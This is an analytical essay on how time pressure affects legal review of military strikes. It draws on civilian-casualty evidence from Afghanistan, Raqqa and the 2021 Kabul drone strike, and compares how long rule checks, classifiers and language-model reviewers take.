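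If a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day and it proposes 200 targets a day, the reviewers have 30 minutes for each target. If it proposes 2,000, they have three minutes. The enemy has not caused this shortage of time. The headquarters may need to hit all 2,000 targets that day because an offensive is about to begin. It should then be able to explain what advantage it would lose by spreading the strikes over a week, and why it could not bring in more reviewers. If its only reason is that the software can produce 2,000 targets, Human Rights Watch has the better argument.

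Wolf's approach does not settle the dispute. Military planners can almost always describe some benefit of going faster, and Wolf does not think that a precaution's benefit and burden need to be proportionate to each other. A court would probably give commanders some latitude in weighing them. Whoever set the pace is responsible for the shortage of time, and a reviewer who has only three minutes for a target may have had no part in that decision. The reviewer must still do what is feasible in three minutes, and may not approve a target unless the available information shows that it is lawful.

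### Do faster tools raise the standard?

Faster software can also increase what the law requires. If checking a building against records of hospitals and schools takes an hour, nobody can do it before a strike that must happen within ten minutes. Once software can do it in five seconds, lack of time no longer excuses skipping it. According to another Lieber Institute article on the 2023 revision, about automation, the meaning of "feasible" has changed along with methods of gathering and processing information.

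Quéguiner similarly argues that states have no duty to buy precise weapons, but that a state that has them must use them where this is practically possible and would spare civilians. One objection is that this holds rich armies to a higher standard than poor ones. Quéguiner replies that feasibility has always depended on what each side has, and that the rule is meant to protect civilians, not to make the contest equal. Another objection is that armies might avoid buying better equipment to keep their obligations low. Quéguiner doubts this because armies want precise weapons mainly for their military benefits. That reply is weaker for a machine legal reviewer, which would offer fewer military benefits than a precise bomb, so an army that feared a stricter standard might not install one.

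Ezekannagha applies the argument to information. Good faith includes a duty to consider relevant information that is accessible and usable, and AI systems make more of it accessible in a short time. She asks whether a commander who fails to understand or use such a system could breach that duty. In her view, the law does not require commanders to use any particular technology or accept every recommendation, but it does require them to learn how their systems work. She thinks the greatest legal danger is that a commander will accept a recommendation as though it had already settled whether an attack is proportionate. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) likewise insist that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use, and that people must keep the authority to override the technology, particularly when time is short.

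A five-second check is worth making only if it is good enough to prevent mistakes. Wolf gives the example of a slower calculation that would halve the number of civilians a system wrongly classifies as targets. If 20 of every 100 proposed targets are civilians, the slower calculation prevents ten of these errors. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it prevents one error for every 200 targets. The law may therefore require the delay in the first case but not in the second. An army has to know its system's error rate to apply this reasoning, and Wolf considers measuring that rate a precaution in its own right.

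In 2025, Wolf found few concrete signs that states intended to let AI decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, rather than only find members of a class that people had already approved. Wolf expects that letting AI decide this would raise the same questions about acceptable error rates. A machine's warning would also have a legal effect, because once it is on the screen it is part of the information available to the commander. A commander who ignores it without any thought will find it harder to claim good faith.

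### Manifestly unlawful orders

Most of the rules discussed so far depend on context, which is difficult to assess in seconds. The rule on manifestly unlawful orders, which concerns the criminal responsibility of subordinates, looks more promising for a fast check. Soldiers generally have to obey orders and may have no lawyer to ask, so the law excuses some of those who carry out an unlawful order, but not if the illegality was obvious.

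The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli case. In October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers who were coming home from work to Kafr Qasim. The villagers did not know that the army had imposed an early curfew, because it had told the village head only about half an hour before the curfew began. Some officers enforcing the same curfew in neighbouring villages let the workers go home. The policemen argued that they had followed orders, but a military court convicted eight of them in 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a sign flying over it "like a black flag". An order does not meet this test if only legal experts can tell that it is illegal.

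Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a crime under orders can escape responsibility only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The article has no such rule for war crimes, so judges have to decide whether a particular order to commit one was manifestly unlawful.

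Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which contains the rules for military trials, soldiers cannot use the defence if they knew that the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Soldiers who refuse an order also take a risk, because a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. That inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

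An order to shoot prisoners is the standard example. Anyone who understands that the people are prisoners knows enough to refuse, however dangerous they were before capture and however urgent the commander says the matter is. The decision does not require weighing harm against military advantage, so more time to think would not change it. The test is meant for a person without legal training who has to decide on the spot. If a machine can recognise what the order describes, it could in principle object within seconds.

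Even here, a program needs an accurate description. If a report calls the prisoners "fighters in the yard", the order looks like one for an ordinary attack. Commanders may also express a criminal order indirectly. According to testimony in the Kafr Qasim trial, when an officer asked about workers returning unaware of the curfew, the answer was an Arabic phrase meaning "may God have mercy on him". The people in the room could understand this from context, but a program checking for an explicit instruction to kill civilians might miss it.

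An order to strike the moving lorry is different because its wording does not show whether it is lawful. If the lorry is carrying rockets along an empty road, the strike is probably lawful. If it is carrying pipes, it is a civilian object. If it is carrying rockets past a crowded school, the attack may be disproportionate. The order could read the same in all three cases, so a fast check of the order alone would give the same answer each time. A person of ordinary sense could recognise the strike as illegal in some of these cases, but only after learning facts that the hurried staff are still trying to establish.

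An attack can breach Article 57 without being obviously criminal to the crew. The manifest-illegality test determines only when a subordinate loses the excuse of having obeyed orders. The duty to suspend an attack also applies well before an order becomes manifestly unlawful. Quéguiner describes an aircrew sent to destroy a command centre who find a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. They must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation that the target is military. Without that confirmation, they may not bomb the building.

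## Do hurried strikes harm civilians more often than planned ones?

Hurried strikes probably harm civilians more often, but the published figures cannot show how much more, or how much of the difference comes from lack of time. The best-known evidence comes from Afghanistan, where US and NATO aircraft bombed some targets that staff had studied for days and others that troops under fire had just reported.

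### Air strikes in Afghanistan, 2006 to 2008

For *Troops in Contact* (2008), Human Rights Watch built a database of every reported air strike in Afghanistan between November 2005 and July 2008. Its researchers took the bombing data from daily summaries by the US air command for the region. The summaries were often vague, so the researchers always used the lowest number of bombs that fitted the text. For civilian deaths, they compared figures from the United Nations, the Afghan human rights commission, a security office for aid groups, hospitals and the press. They also interviewed villagers, commanders and military lawyers.

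Human Rights Watch counted 116 civilians killed in 13 bombings in Afghanistan in 2006, 321 killed in 22 bombings in 2007, and at least 119 killed in 12 bombings in the first seven months of 2008. Only two of these bombings were planned strikes, one in 2006 and one in 2007.

At most two of the 47 deadly bombings were planned, and even those two are doubtful. The 2006 strike killed four people in a house, and it is unclear whether anyone had planned it in advance. The 2007 strike killed seven people at a religious school, but it is missing from the Air Force's summaries, and some military sources thought a ground-launched rocket had hit the building.

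The other 45 were dynamic strikes, often called in by ground troops who had unexpectedly met the enemy. The military calls this "troops in contact," the phrase that gave the study its title. In other cases, forces were chasing insurgents into villages or firing first because they expected an attack.

Before a planned strike, observers or drones looked for civilians around the target for hours or days. Staff made a formal collateral damage estimate, and the pilot had to see the target and could call off the attack. When troops were under fire, a rough field estimate was one of the only checks, and the soldier making it might be under fire too. A senior US military lawyer told Human Rights Watch that US forces never bombed a compound when they knew civilians were inside, and that "problems happen when we don't know."

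A change of tactics midway through the period allows a partial test. After President Hamid Karzai protested, NATO and the United States announced in July 2007 that they would use smaller bombs, delay attacks where civilians might be harmed and leave house searches to the Afghan army. US planners said they also had orders to withdraw where possible when troops met the enemy, rather than call for aircraft at once.

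Of the 321 civilians killed in 2007, 272 died in the first seven months and 49 in the last five. The monthly average fell from about 39 to 10, even though the tonnage of bombs increased. Slowing down may have saved lives, but Human Rights Watch gives another main reason for the fall: the strikes had shifted to thinly populated mountains. Smaller bombs could also have reduced deaths without giving anyone more time to decide.

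In the first seven months of 2008, the average rose again to 17 deaths a month. Human Rights Watch concluded that the new tactics did not appear to have made a systematic difference. That conclusion may be too harsh, because the monthly average was still less than half that of early 2007, even though US aircraft dropped about as much ordnance in June and July 2008 as in all of 2006. But the 2008 count relied on fewer sources, and it ended before 22 August, when air strikes killed many civilians in the village of Azizabad.

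### Raqqa and the Joint Staff review

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, completed two relevant studies for the Pentagon. One, *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*, examines the 2017 battle for the Islamic State group's capital in Syria. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people and read thousands of pages of military records, according to a RAND summary that Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently republished as *Civilian Casualties*.

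The vast majority of the air strikes in Raqqa were dynamic. The Syrian Democratic Forces, the local alliance that did most of the ground fighting, called for strikes when snipers pinned down its fighters. US planners often had only minutes to assess the target and look for civilians nearby.

But RAND attributed the harm to more than haste. Planners were "starved of local information" because the United States had few intelligence sources in the city, and aerial cameras could not see families sheltering in basements. Islamic State fighters had hung canopies over the streets and used civilians as human shields. The local forces were short of men and often preferred to have a whole building destroyed rather than search it for one sniper.

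Some of the causes were decisions commanders made long before any particular strike. They had encircled the city, which made it much harder for civilians to leave. They had also kept most of their troops out of it, as CBS News reported, and so lacked reliable information for telling fighters from civilians. More infantry could have learned from residents where people were sheltering, according to the RAND findings in Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). An extra hour of aerial video might not have shown the planners that civilians were inside a building.

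RAND's other study, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), covers US policy as a whole. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues examined how the military assesses and investigates harm after a strike. They found reasons to distrust the military's own counts of civilian casualties, but did not compare how often hurried and planned strikes kill civilians.

A planned strike leaves an intelligence file, a record of why staff chose the weapon and a collateral damage estimate, while a self-defence strike may leave much less. In the campaign against the Islamic State group, staff assessing reports of civilian casualties had the most trouble finding video and damage assessments for self-defence strikes. Reviews of aerial video can also miss civilian casualties, as they did in 19 of 21 Afghan cases from 2010 in which investigators on the ground found them.

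Officials often rejected reports of casualties because no casualties were visible. For Raqqa, the US-led coalition accepted responsibility for 240 civilian casualties, including 178 deaths, whereas a group of organisations led by Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars estimated between 774 and 1,600. If hurried strikes have the thinnest records, official counts probably understate their harm the most.

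The Joint Staff reviewed civilian casualties from US air and artillery strikes in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa between 2015 and 2017. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered the study in December 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019), and the study group finished it in April 2018.

One of its topics was delegated authority, which lets lower-ranking commanders approve strikes without sending each request up the chain of command. This saves time, so if it had led to more civilian deaths, that would suggest that faster approval is dangerous. The Cipher Brief reports that the study group did not consider delegation a major factor in the increase in civilian casualties during the campaign against the Islamic State group. The group also found that commanders had clear written guidance on protecting civilians in both deliberate and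 dynamic strikes.

This is weak evidence that faster approval is harmless. According to a footnote cited by Just Security, the review does not try to explain why casualties rose. The Pentagon also blacked out the whole section on cities before releasing the review. Two members of the study group disputed a related finding that positive identification procedures did not add to the risk. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, they argued that misidentification was a main cause of civilian casualties and that a study based on interviews would tend to miss it, because soldiers are generally unaware of having misidentified someone. Interviews about delegation have a similar weakness, because a junior commander who approved a bad strike may have no way of knowing whether a general would have stopped it.

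### What the counts leave out

According to Human Rights Watch's figures, nearly all the deadly bombings were unplanned. But the study does not give the total numbers of planned and unplanned strikes, so its figures don't establish whether an unplanned strike was more likely to kill civilians.

The answer depends heavily on the missing number, the share of all strikes that were unplanned. If US and NATO forces in Afghanistan carried out equal numbers of planned and unplanned strikes, an unplanned one was at least 22 times as likely to kill civilians. If 96 of every 100 strikes were unplanned, there was no difference. Jones estimates that about 85 per cent of targets in the later campaign against the Islamic State group were dynamic. At that share, an unplanned strike in Afghanistan would have been about four times as likely to kill civilians, but nobody has shown that the mix there was the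 same.

The totals for that later campaign also combine planned and dynamic strikes. The Department of Defense reported 29,358 coalition strikes between August 2014 and April 2018 and at least 892 civilian deaths, or about three deaths for every hundred strikes. In late 2018, the Pentagon stopped publishing the times and places of strikes in Syria, which made it harder for outsiders to tell the two kinds apart.

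Several other figures are missing:

- how many civilians were near each target
- how long staff had between finding the target and releasing the weapon
- how many proposed strikes staff rejected under each process
- what happened to troops who asked for a strike and did not get one

Rejected strikes matter because a count of deaths does not include a planned attack that staff call off when children appear. What happens to the troops also matters, since people can die while they wait. US and British planners told Human Rights Watch that troops who met the enemy usually had instructions to withdraw without an air strike, and that aircraft most often bombed when withdrawal was impossible.

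Comparing planned and unplanned strikes would not isolate the effect of time, even with complete data, because hurried strikes differ in other ways. Planners can choose a remote target or an hour when the streets are empty. Troops who walk into an ambush have to fight wherever the enemy is, and the Taliban sometimes forced villagers to stay in their homes while fighters shot from inside. Many of these ambushes happened because the troops had poor intelligence about where the insurgents were. Poor intelligence could therefore cause both the emergency and a mistake about who was in a targeted house.

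The rules also differed. NATO troops acting in defence could call in aircraft only against "manifest and overwhelming force". For US troops, the threat of imminent force was enough, and a US general said "imminent" did not have to mean "instantaneous". Some American strikes may have killed civilians because the rules allowed force against less certain threats, regardless of how much time the troops had.

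Unplanned strikes are also not always fast. On 4 March 2007, insurgents fired a rocket at a US outpost in Nijrab district and missed. US forces saw two armed men go into a compound, and the outpost shelled the village with mortars for an hour. An aircraft then dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on a house, killing five women, three children and an elderly man. A relative said that American soldiers had searched the same house the day before and had seen women and children there. If the relative was right, US forces already had the most important fact about the house and had an hour to find it before the bombing.

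To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to compare strikes with similar targets, surroundings and intelligence but different amounts of preparation time. Human Rights Watch, RAND and the Joint Staff did not make this comparison. Haste still probably contributes to the harm, because many of the checks that reveal civilians, such as watching a house to see who lives there, take hours or days.

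### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

Watching a target for a long time does not always prevent a mistake. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a parked car in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Commanders treated it as a self-defence strike, so it would count as hurried in most statistics, but their staff had followed the car for about eight hours.

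Three days before the drone strike, an attack at the airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie (2021), who led U.S. Central Command, said at a press briefing that commanders at the airport and in the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks in the 36 hours before the strike, some contradictory. He said the intelligence repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

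On the morning of the strike, up to six drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to the Islamic State group's Afghan branch. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52, and two men got out and collected a bag. Over the day, the car picked up and dropped off passengers and stopped twice at a building that housed the office of the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. In the afternoon, the drones filmed men loading the boot with items that military staff took to be explosives. At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it at 4:53.

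McKenzie told reporters that "this was not a rushed strike", but at the same briefing he spoke of "extreme time pressure" and said the staff had not had time to develop a pattern of life, the record of who normally comes and goes at a place. Both statements can be true, because the staff had watched the car for eight hours but had seen it in the courtyard for only two minutes.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then investigated the strike and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in it. He found no violation of the law of war. According to the Department of Defense's summary fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the deaths resulted from execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

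Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the staff had connected the Corolla with the suspect compound, they interpreted everything its driver did with that connection in mind. The driver was an aid worker carrying a computer bag, and the staff noticed that it resembled the one used in the airport attack. According to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*, Said explained that once someone looks suspicious, "every activity they take thereafter you start seeing it through that lens". More hours of film gave the staff more ordinary actions to misread, which strengthened their mistaken belief.

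The staff also failed to notice the children and reported only two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that Said's team found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias and a review of how staff check for civilians before an urgent strike. He also recommended sharing information more widely within the strike cell and with its supporting staff elsewhere, so that more people could ask, "What else could it be?" Townhall's *Pentagon Says No Negligence in Biden's Botched Afghan Drone Strike* quotes these remarks at length. A lawyer who questioned analysts as Huntley did would have asked much the same question, and it would have taken only a few minutes.

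Said, who investigated the strike, had "the luxury of time" and could study the data for weeks, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The strike cell had only hours to absorb the same data. This suggests that people with more time to study the film could have spotted the child. However, the investigators already knew that children had died, so unlike someone reviewing the film at 4:52, they knew what to look for and roughly when.

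The full investigation is classified, so outsiders cannot judge when the staff should have begun to doubt that the car was a threat. Said also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* is somewhat sceptical of that warning. The strike shows that a target can be misidentified even after eight hours of surveillance, though a single case cannot show how often long surveillance ends in error.

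### Time to think and time to find out

A reviewer can be short of two kinds of time. Fact-gathering time is the time available to get facts the reviewer doesn't yet have, for example by sending the drone round again, calling the patrol that searched the house or checking a building against a register. Thinking time is the time available to reason about facts the reviewer already has, for example by comparing explanations, noticing a contradiction or applying the rules. The two overlap in practice, because reviewers often discover which fact is missing by thinking about the case.

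Troops under fire in Afghanistan mainly lacked time to gather facts. NATO lawyers told Human Rights Watch that forces sometimes did not know who was in the area they were bombing. Reasoning alone could not have told them who was in a compound, but it could have led them to recognise that they did not know. That would have been useful if they were able to withdraw instead of bombing.

At Nijrab, by contrast, an hour of mortar fire left time to think and to ask about the house. If the relative was right, the previous day's patrol could have answered by radio.

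In Raqqa, planners who had only minutes for a target lacked time both to think and to gather facts. More time to think would have helped little when they had so few facts, and more time to gather facts would have helped only if they had some way to learn who was in the basements. More time to think also cannot make up for outdated records, which reportedly caused a later strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

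In Kabul, the staff had hours to gather facts about the car and think about them. They spent much of that time collecting more footage of the same kind, which fitted their theory but did not test it. Finding out whose office the car had visited would have been a better test. In the courtyard case, the staff had only two minutes to look for civilians and interpret what they saw.

A fast machine legal reviewer would mainly save thinking time. Suppose the lawyer at the garage needs two minutes to weigh the analysts' answers and a program needs five seconds. The staff would gain almost two minutes, enough for most of the drone's three-minute second look. Civilians would benefit if the staff used the time for that second look, but not if the commander just fired sooner.

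If staff in Kabul had told a legal review program that men had loaded explosives into the car, the program would have relied on their mistake. To catch the error, it would have had to request the evidence for what the items were, and the staff would have needed enough time to check it.

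## How long does a machine legal review take, step by step?

The five seconds assumed for the program at the garage covered only its computing time. Latency covers the commander's whole wait, during which five things have to happen:

1. Someone assembles the facts: what the analysts saw, who is nearby, which weapon is available and which rules of engagement apply.
2. The system sends this case file to the computer that runs the reviewer.
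3. The reviewer computes an answer.
4. The reviewer looks up records it needs, such as the no-strike list.
5. A person reads the answer and acts on it.

The steps don't always run in order. A language model may pause partway through its analysis to retrieve a record from the database, then continue. Five look-ups of two seconds each add ten seconds if they run one after another, but two if they run at the same time.

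Sending a few pages of text takes a fraction of a second over a good link. If the link is down, as it was for Major Casey, the machine reviewer has to run on a computer at the command post.

Assembling the facts can take much longer, and speed tests usually leave it out. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI timed commercial language models from just before its computer sent the request, so its figures include uploading, queueing and the return trip, but not preparing the text. Targeting software could fill in a case file within seconds. But if an analyst had entered the objects on the lorry as "rockets", the software would copy the word without the analyst's doubts.

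### Rule checks and the ethical governor

The fastest review systems compare a proposed strike with fixed rules and lists. The best-known early design is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built in simulation in 2009. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working program that reasoned explicitly about ethics.

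The governor was meant for armed drones that would select targets themselves. It sits between the control software, which proposes an attack, and the weapons. It first converts sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "target identified" or "target near a hospital". It then applies four tests:

1. **Identification.** The drone's sensors attach a degree of certainty to each possible target. The certainty must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
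2. **Prohibitions.** Each prohibition is a logical formula. The ban on attacking cultural property, for instance, applies if "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark" are both true. A single prohibition that applies is enough to block the attack.
3. **Obligations.** At least one rule of engagement must require the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Otherwise the drone does not fire.
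4. **Proportionality.** The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might have died.

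An ordinary computer can evaluate thousands of such formulas in well under a second, so the governor can repeat its checks each time the control software proposes an action. It can also report which rule blocked an attack.

The prototype governor tests proportionality quickly, but the test is weak because it only looks up a judgement that its designers made before they knew anything about the strike. A table lists five levels of military importance and the harm acceptable at each. At the lowest level the governor allows no collateral damage, and at the highest it allows even damage classed as "high". Arkin's group made these values up for the demonstration. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportionate.

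The design also assumes that sensors can identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. At the garage, the governor could compare the lorry's position with the clinic's almost instantly, but it would depend on another system to tell rockets from pipes. If the certainty was too low, the drone could move to get a better view, which would take as long as it would for a human crew.

### Trained classifiers

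A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Given an image of the lorry, it might label the load "rockets" with a score of 0.8. This normally takes less than a second per image.

The US military's Maven programme uses such models to find objects in drone and satellite images. *THE MAVEN PROGRAM*, a page by the contractor Everforth ECS, quotes the director of the agency that runs Maven as saying in 2025 that its models' latency had improved by 80 per cent in a year. The quotation gives no figure in seconds, but if latency fell by 80 per cent, a model that had needed five seconds would now need one.

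A classifier can help with positive identification and detect people in the road. But someone still has to decide whether a score of 0.8 amounts to reasonable certainty, and whether the expected harm is excessive. In principle, engineers could train a classifier directly on past strikes that lawyers had labelled lawful or unlawful. But they would need many reliable examples, and the records of hurried strikes are often thin or secret.

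### Language models

Language models process text in tokens, which are on average slightly shorter than a word. They can read many tokens at once but write them one at a time, so writing a long answer usually takes far more time than reading a long question.

Epoch AI measured how quickly current models read. With its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol began to answer a prompt of 50,000 tokens (roughly 40,000 words) after about 1.3 seconds, and one of 850,000 tokens after about 17 seconds. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each additional 10,000 tokens added only about 0.13 seconds. A machine reviewer could therefore read the complete rules of engagement and a thick target folder with little delay.

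Writing speed matters more. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes three seconds to write a 300-token answer and 60 seconds to write a 6,000-token analysis. At 1,000 tokens a second, the answer takes 0.3 seconds and the analysis takes six.

Real models cover this whole range. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, writes about 78 tokens a second. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists 222 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1,075 for Mercury 2, a model from the company Inception. At these speeds, the writing alone would take:

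| Model | Tokens per second | 300-token answer | 6,000-token analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 3.8 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 1.4 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 0.3 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

Customers can sometimes pay for more speed. In February 2026, Anthropic began selling a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. For long prompts, it cost six times the normal rate, based on the prices Willison (2026) reported. An army would probably pay that for a strike review, since each review uses little text.

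But the most capable models write a lot before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, measures how long each takes to begin its answer. In November 2026, the ten highest-scoring models with a recorded time took between 36 and 337 seconds, and half of them took more than two and a half minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant took about two seconds. Celeris-1, which Artificial Analysis ranks as one of the two fastest models at generating text, took 0.7 seconds.

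One of the models in between began its answer in 4.9 seconds and scored 36 on the leaderboard's general intelligence scale, where the top model scored 65. These scores do not measure knowledge of the law of armed conflict, so they cannot show how much legal judgement a commander would lose by choosing the faster model. Waiting longer is worthwhile only if the extra reasoning improves the verdict.

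A reviewer that also opened files and searched databases would need more time. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the same ten models took 10 to 42 minutes to complete each task. Those tasks were not strike reviews, but the times suggest that a thorough machine investigation could easily miss a ten-minute deadline.

#### What a language model can judge

Unlike the ethical governor, a language model can handle facts its designers did not put into a formula. If the case file records that children play in the road until dusk, the model can connect this with the time of the strike and suggest waiting.

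*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 military scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. It also tested whether five large models could judge the legality of decisions in 27 of those scenarios. When the models worked through checklists written by military law experts, they agreed with the experts' verdicts 88.9 per cent of the time on average. Without the checklists, agreement fell to 71.1 per cent, and the models judged a fifth of the lawful decisions unlawful.

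The sample was small. The percentages imply that only 13 of the decisions were lawful, so one error changed a model's false alarm rate by almost eight percentage points. The models also judged written scenarios whose facts nobody had to verify.

#### Models on a laptop

Most of these speeds depend on a connection to a large data centre. Li and colleagues also ran three small models on a gaming laptop, which is closer to what Major Casey might have at a command post. The models averaged 27 to 31 seconds per decision, far more than the study's five-second limit.

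Compressing the small models, by storing their internal numbers less precisely, reduced the average time to between 17 and 20 seconds, but they still met the time limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. Compression also made their decisions worse. Before compression, their decisions complied with the relevant legal limits in 31 to 38.5 per cent of cases, and with the strongest compression this fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. The figure for the best model in a data centre was 92 per cent.

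In this part of the study, the models proposed military actions instead of reviewing someone else's, so the figures don't measure how often they would err as legal reviewers. Newer small models may also do better. But the small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected, which is a basic mistake for any reviewer.

### The four kinds compared

The times below cover computing only. They are approximate, and those for language models assume a working connection to a data centre.

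| Reviewer | Computing time | What it can judge | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or list check | Well under a second | Whether stated facts match a fixed rule | Correct facts and an up-to-date list |
| Trained classifier | Usually under a second per image | What an object probably is | A clear image similar to its training examples |
| Language model answering at once | About one to five seconds | How written rules apply to a described case | A complete and accurate description |
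| Language model that reasons first | About five seconds to several minutes | The same, with alternatives and objections worked out in writing | A complete and accurate description, and enough time |

A force can use more than one of these. For example, a list check could run on every proposed strike while a slower model examines the difficult ones.

### Reading the answer

A 300-token answer contains about 240 words. An officer needs about a minute to read it, whether the model wrote it in 3 seconds or 0.3 seconds.

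Checking the answer takes longer than reading it. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) estimates that a legal expert spends three to four minutes checking each machine answer to a set of civilian legal questions. A military lawyer who knew the case might be quicker, but an unfamiliar argument about proportionality could easily take more than four minutes.

Designers can shorten the reading time by showing only a verdict. "Lawful" takes a second to read, but like a human lawyer's bare "yes", it leaves out the assumptions behind it. A better short answer would add the fact the verdict depends on most, such as "lawful only if the objects are rockets".

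People in a hurry may also skip the reading. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of an attack, describes an analyst who has three minutes to check a machine's claim that a man belongs to the enemy army. The analyst reads some of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms the claim. A fictional scene is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why any estimate of latency should include the time a person needs to read the evidence.

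The delay also depends on what the system is allowed to do when it raises an objection. A warning has no effect until someone notices it, whereas an automatic hold stops the strike as soon as the model produces its verdict, and the officer can read the reasons afterwards. Automatic holds don't speed up approvals if a person still has to understand each approval before the weapon is released.

### Tools for lawyers and the 97 per cent claim

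The existing tools mostly help people prepare or check information. In January 2022, the software company VISIMO (2022) announced an Air Force contract to develop a legal assistant tool with West Point, the US Army's academy. The tool was meant to use language processing and image analysis to help military lawyers review targeting packages, the files on proposed targets. VISIMO's chief data scientist called the lawyers' largely manual process a "bottleneck" that endangered troops.

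The contract covered only the first phase of development, and the announcement gave no figures for speed or accuracy. The plan was to assist lawyers, so a lawyer would still have had to read the results.

Other projects are further from strike review. A 2026 Air Force call for AI tools for its lawyers, listed by HigherGov, concerns military justice and case management. West Point cadets have developed training software that scores the ethics of tactical decisions, and a philosophy course is testing it. But officers already have access to general chatbots, such as GenAI.mil in the United States and DefGPT in the Netherlands. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam expect that commanders could ask these chatbots for legal assessments of planned operations, and they are studying the risks.

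The *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), makes the most striking claim about speed. The centre, which helps US forces reduce civilian harm, built an AI assistant and worked with a company to connect it to the Maven Smart System, software that combines information for commanders and their staff. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

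During an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, staff who deal with civilian affairs tried the assistant. The department reports that the assistant cut the time they needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent.

The figure measures how much faster the staff completed one task. A cut of 97 per cent would turn ten hours into 18 minutes, or 100 minutes into three. The department does not give the starting time, the number of records the staff checked or the share they got right. It also does not report whether the information changed any decision to strike.

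The task was also only part of what a legal review needs, because after validating a record that a building is a school, someone must still identify the target and weigh the harm. If this validation took four minutes of a ten-minute review, the assistant would cut it to about seven seconds, but the whole review would still take a little over six minutes, a saving of 39 per cent.

Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, object that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. They also worry that the tool may simply speed up targeting. The department writes that the tool freed staff for other tasks but does not say which. That same year, the department cut the centre's staff from about 40 people to nine.

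A faster check could still protect civilians if it let staff examine records they would otherwise have skipped. To find out, the department would have to compare the errors made with and without the assistant under the same deadline.

### What a faster model cannot shorten

Suppose an analyst needs 90 seconds to describe the lorry and its surroundings. Sending the file takes one second and the look-ups take four. The model then spends 60 seconds on a 6,000-token analysis that ends with a 240-word justification. The commander takes another 60 seconds to read the justification, which brings the total to 215 seconds.

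A model ten times as fast would shorten the wait by only a quarter, to 161 seconds. Even a model that needed no time would leave a wait of 155 seconds. To shorten it further, the staff would have to prepare the file sooner or give the commander less to read.

Software could start collecting reports for the file while the drone was still tracking the lorry, and another model could summarise them. A fast reviewer could then repeat its analysis whenever a report changed, so an early opinion would not go out of date unnoticed.

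The review takes longer when facts are missing. If nobody knows whether the objects are rockets, the drone needs three minutes for a second look, and the commander's wait grows from 215 to 395 seconds. The faster model would cut that wait by only 14 per cent, because the request for a second look could go out earlier but the look itself would still take three minutes.

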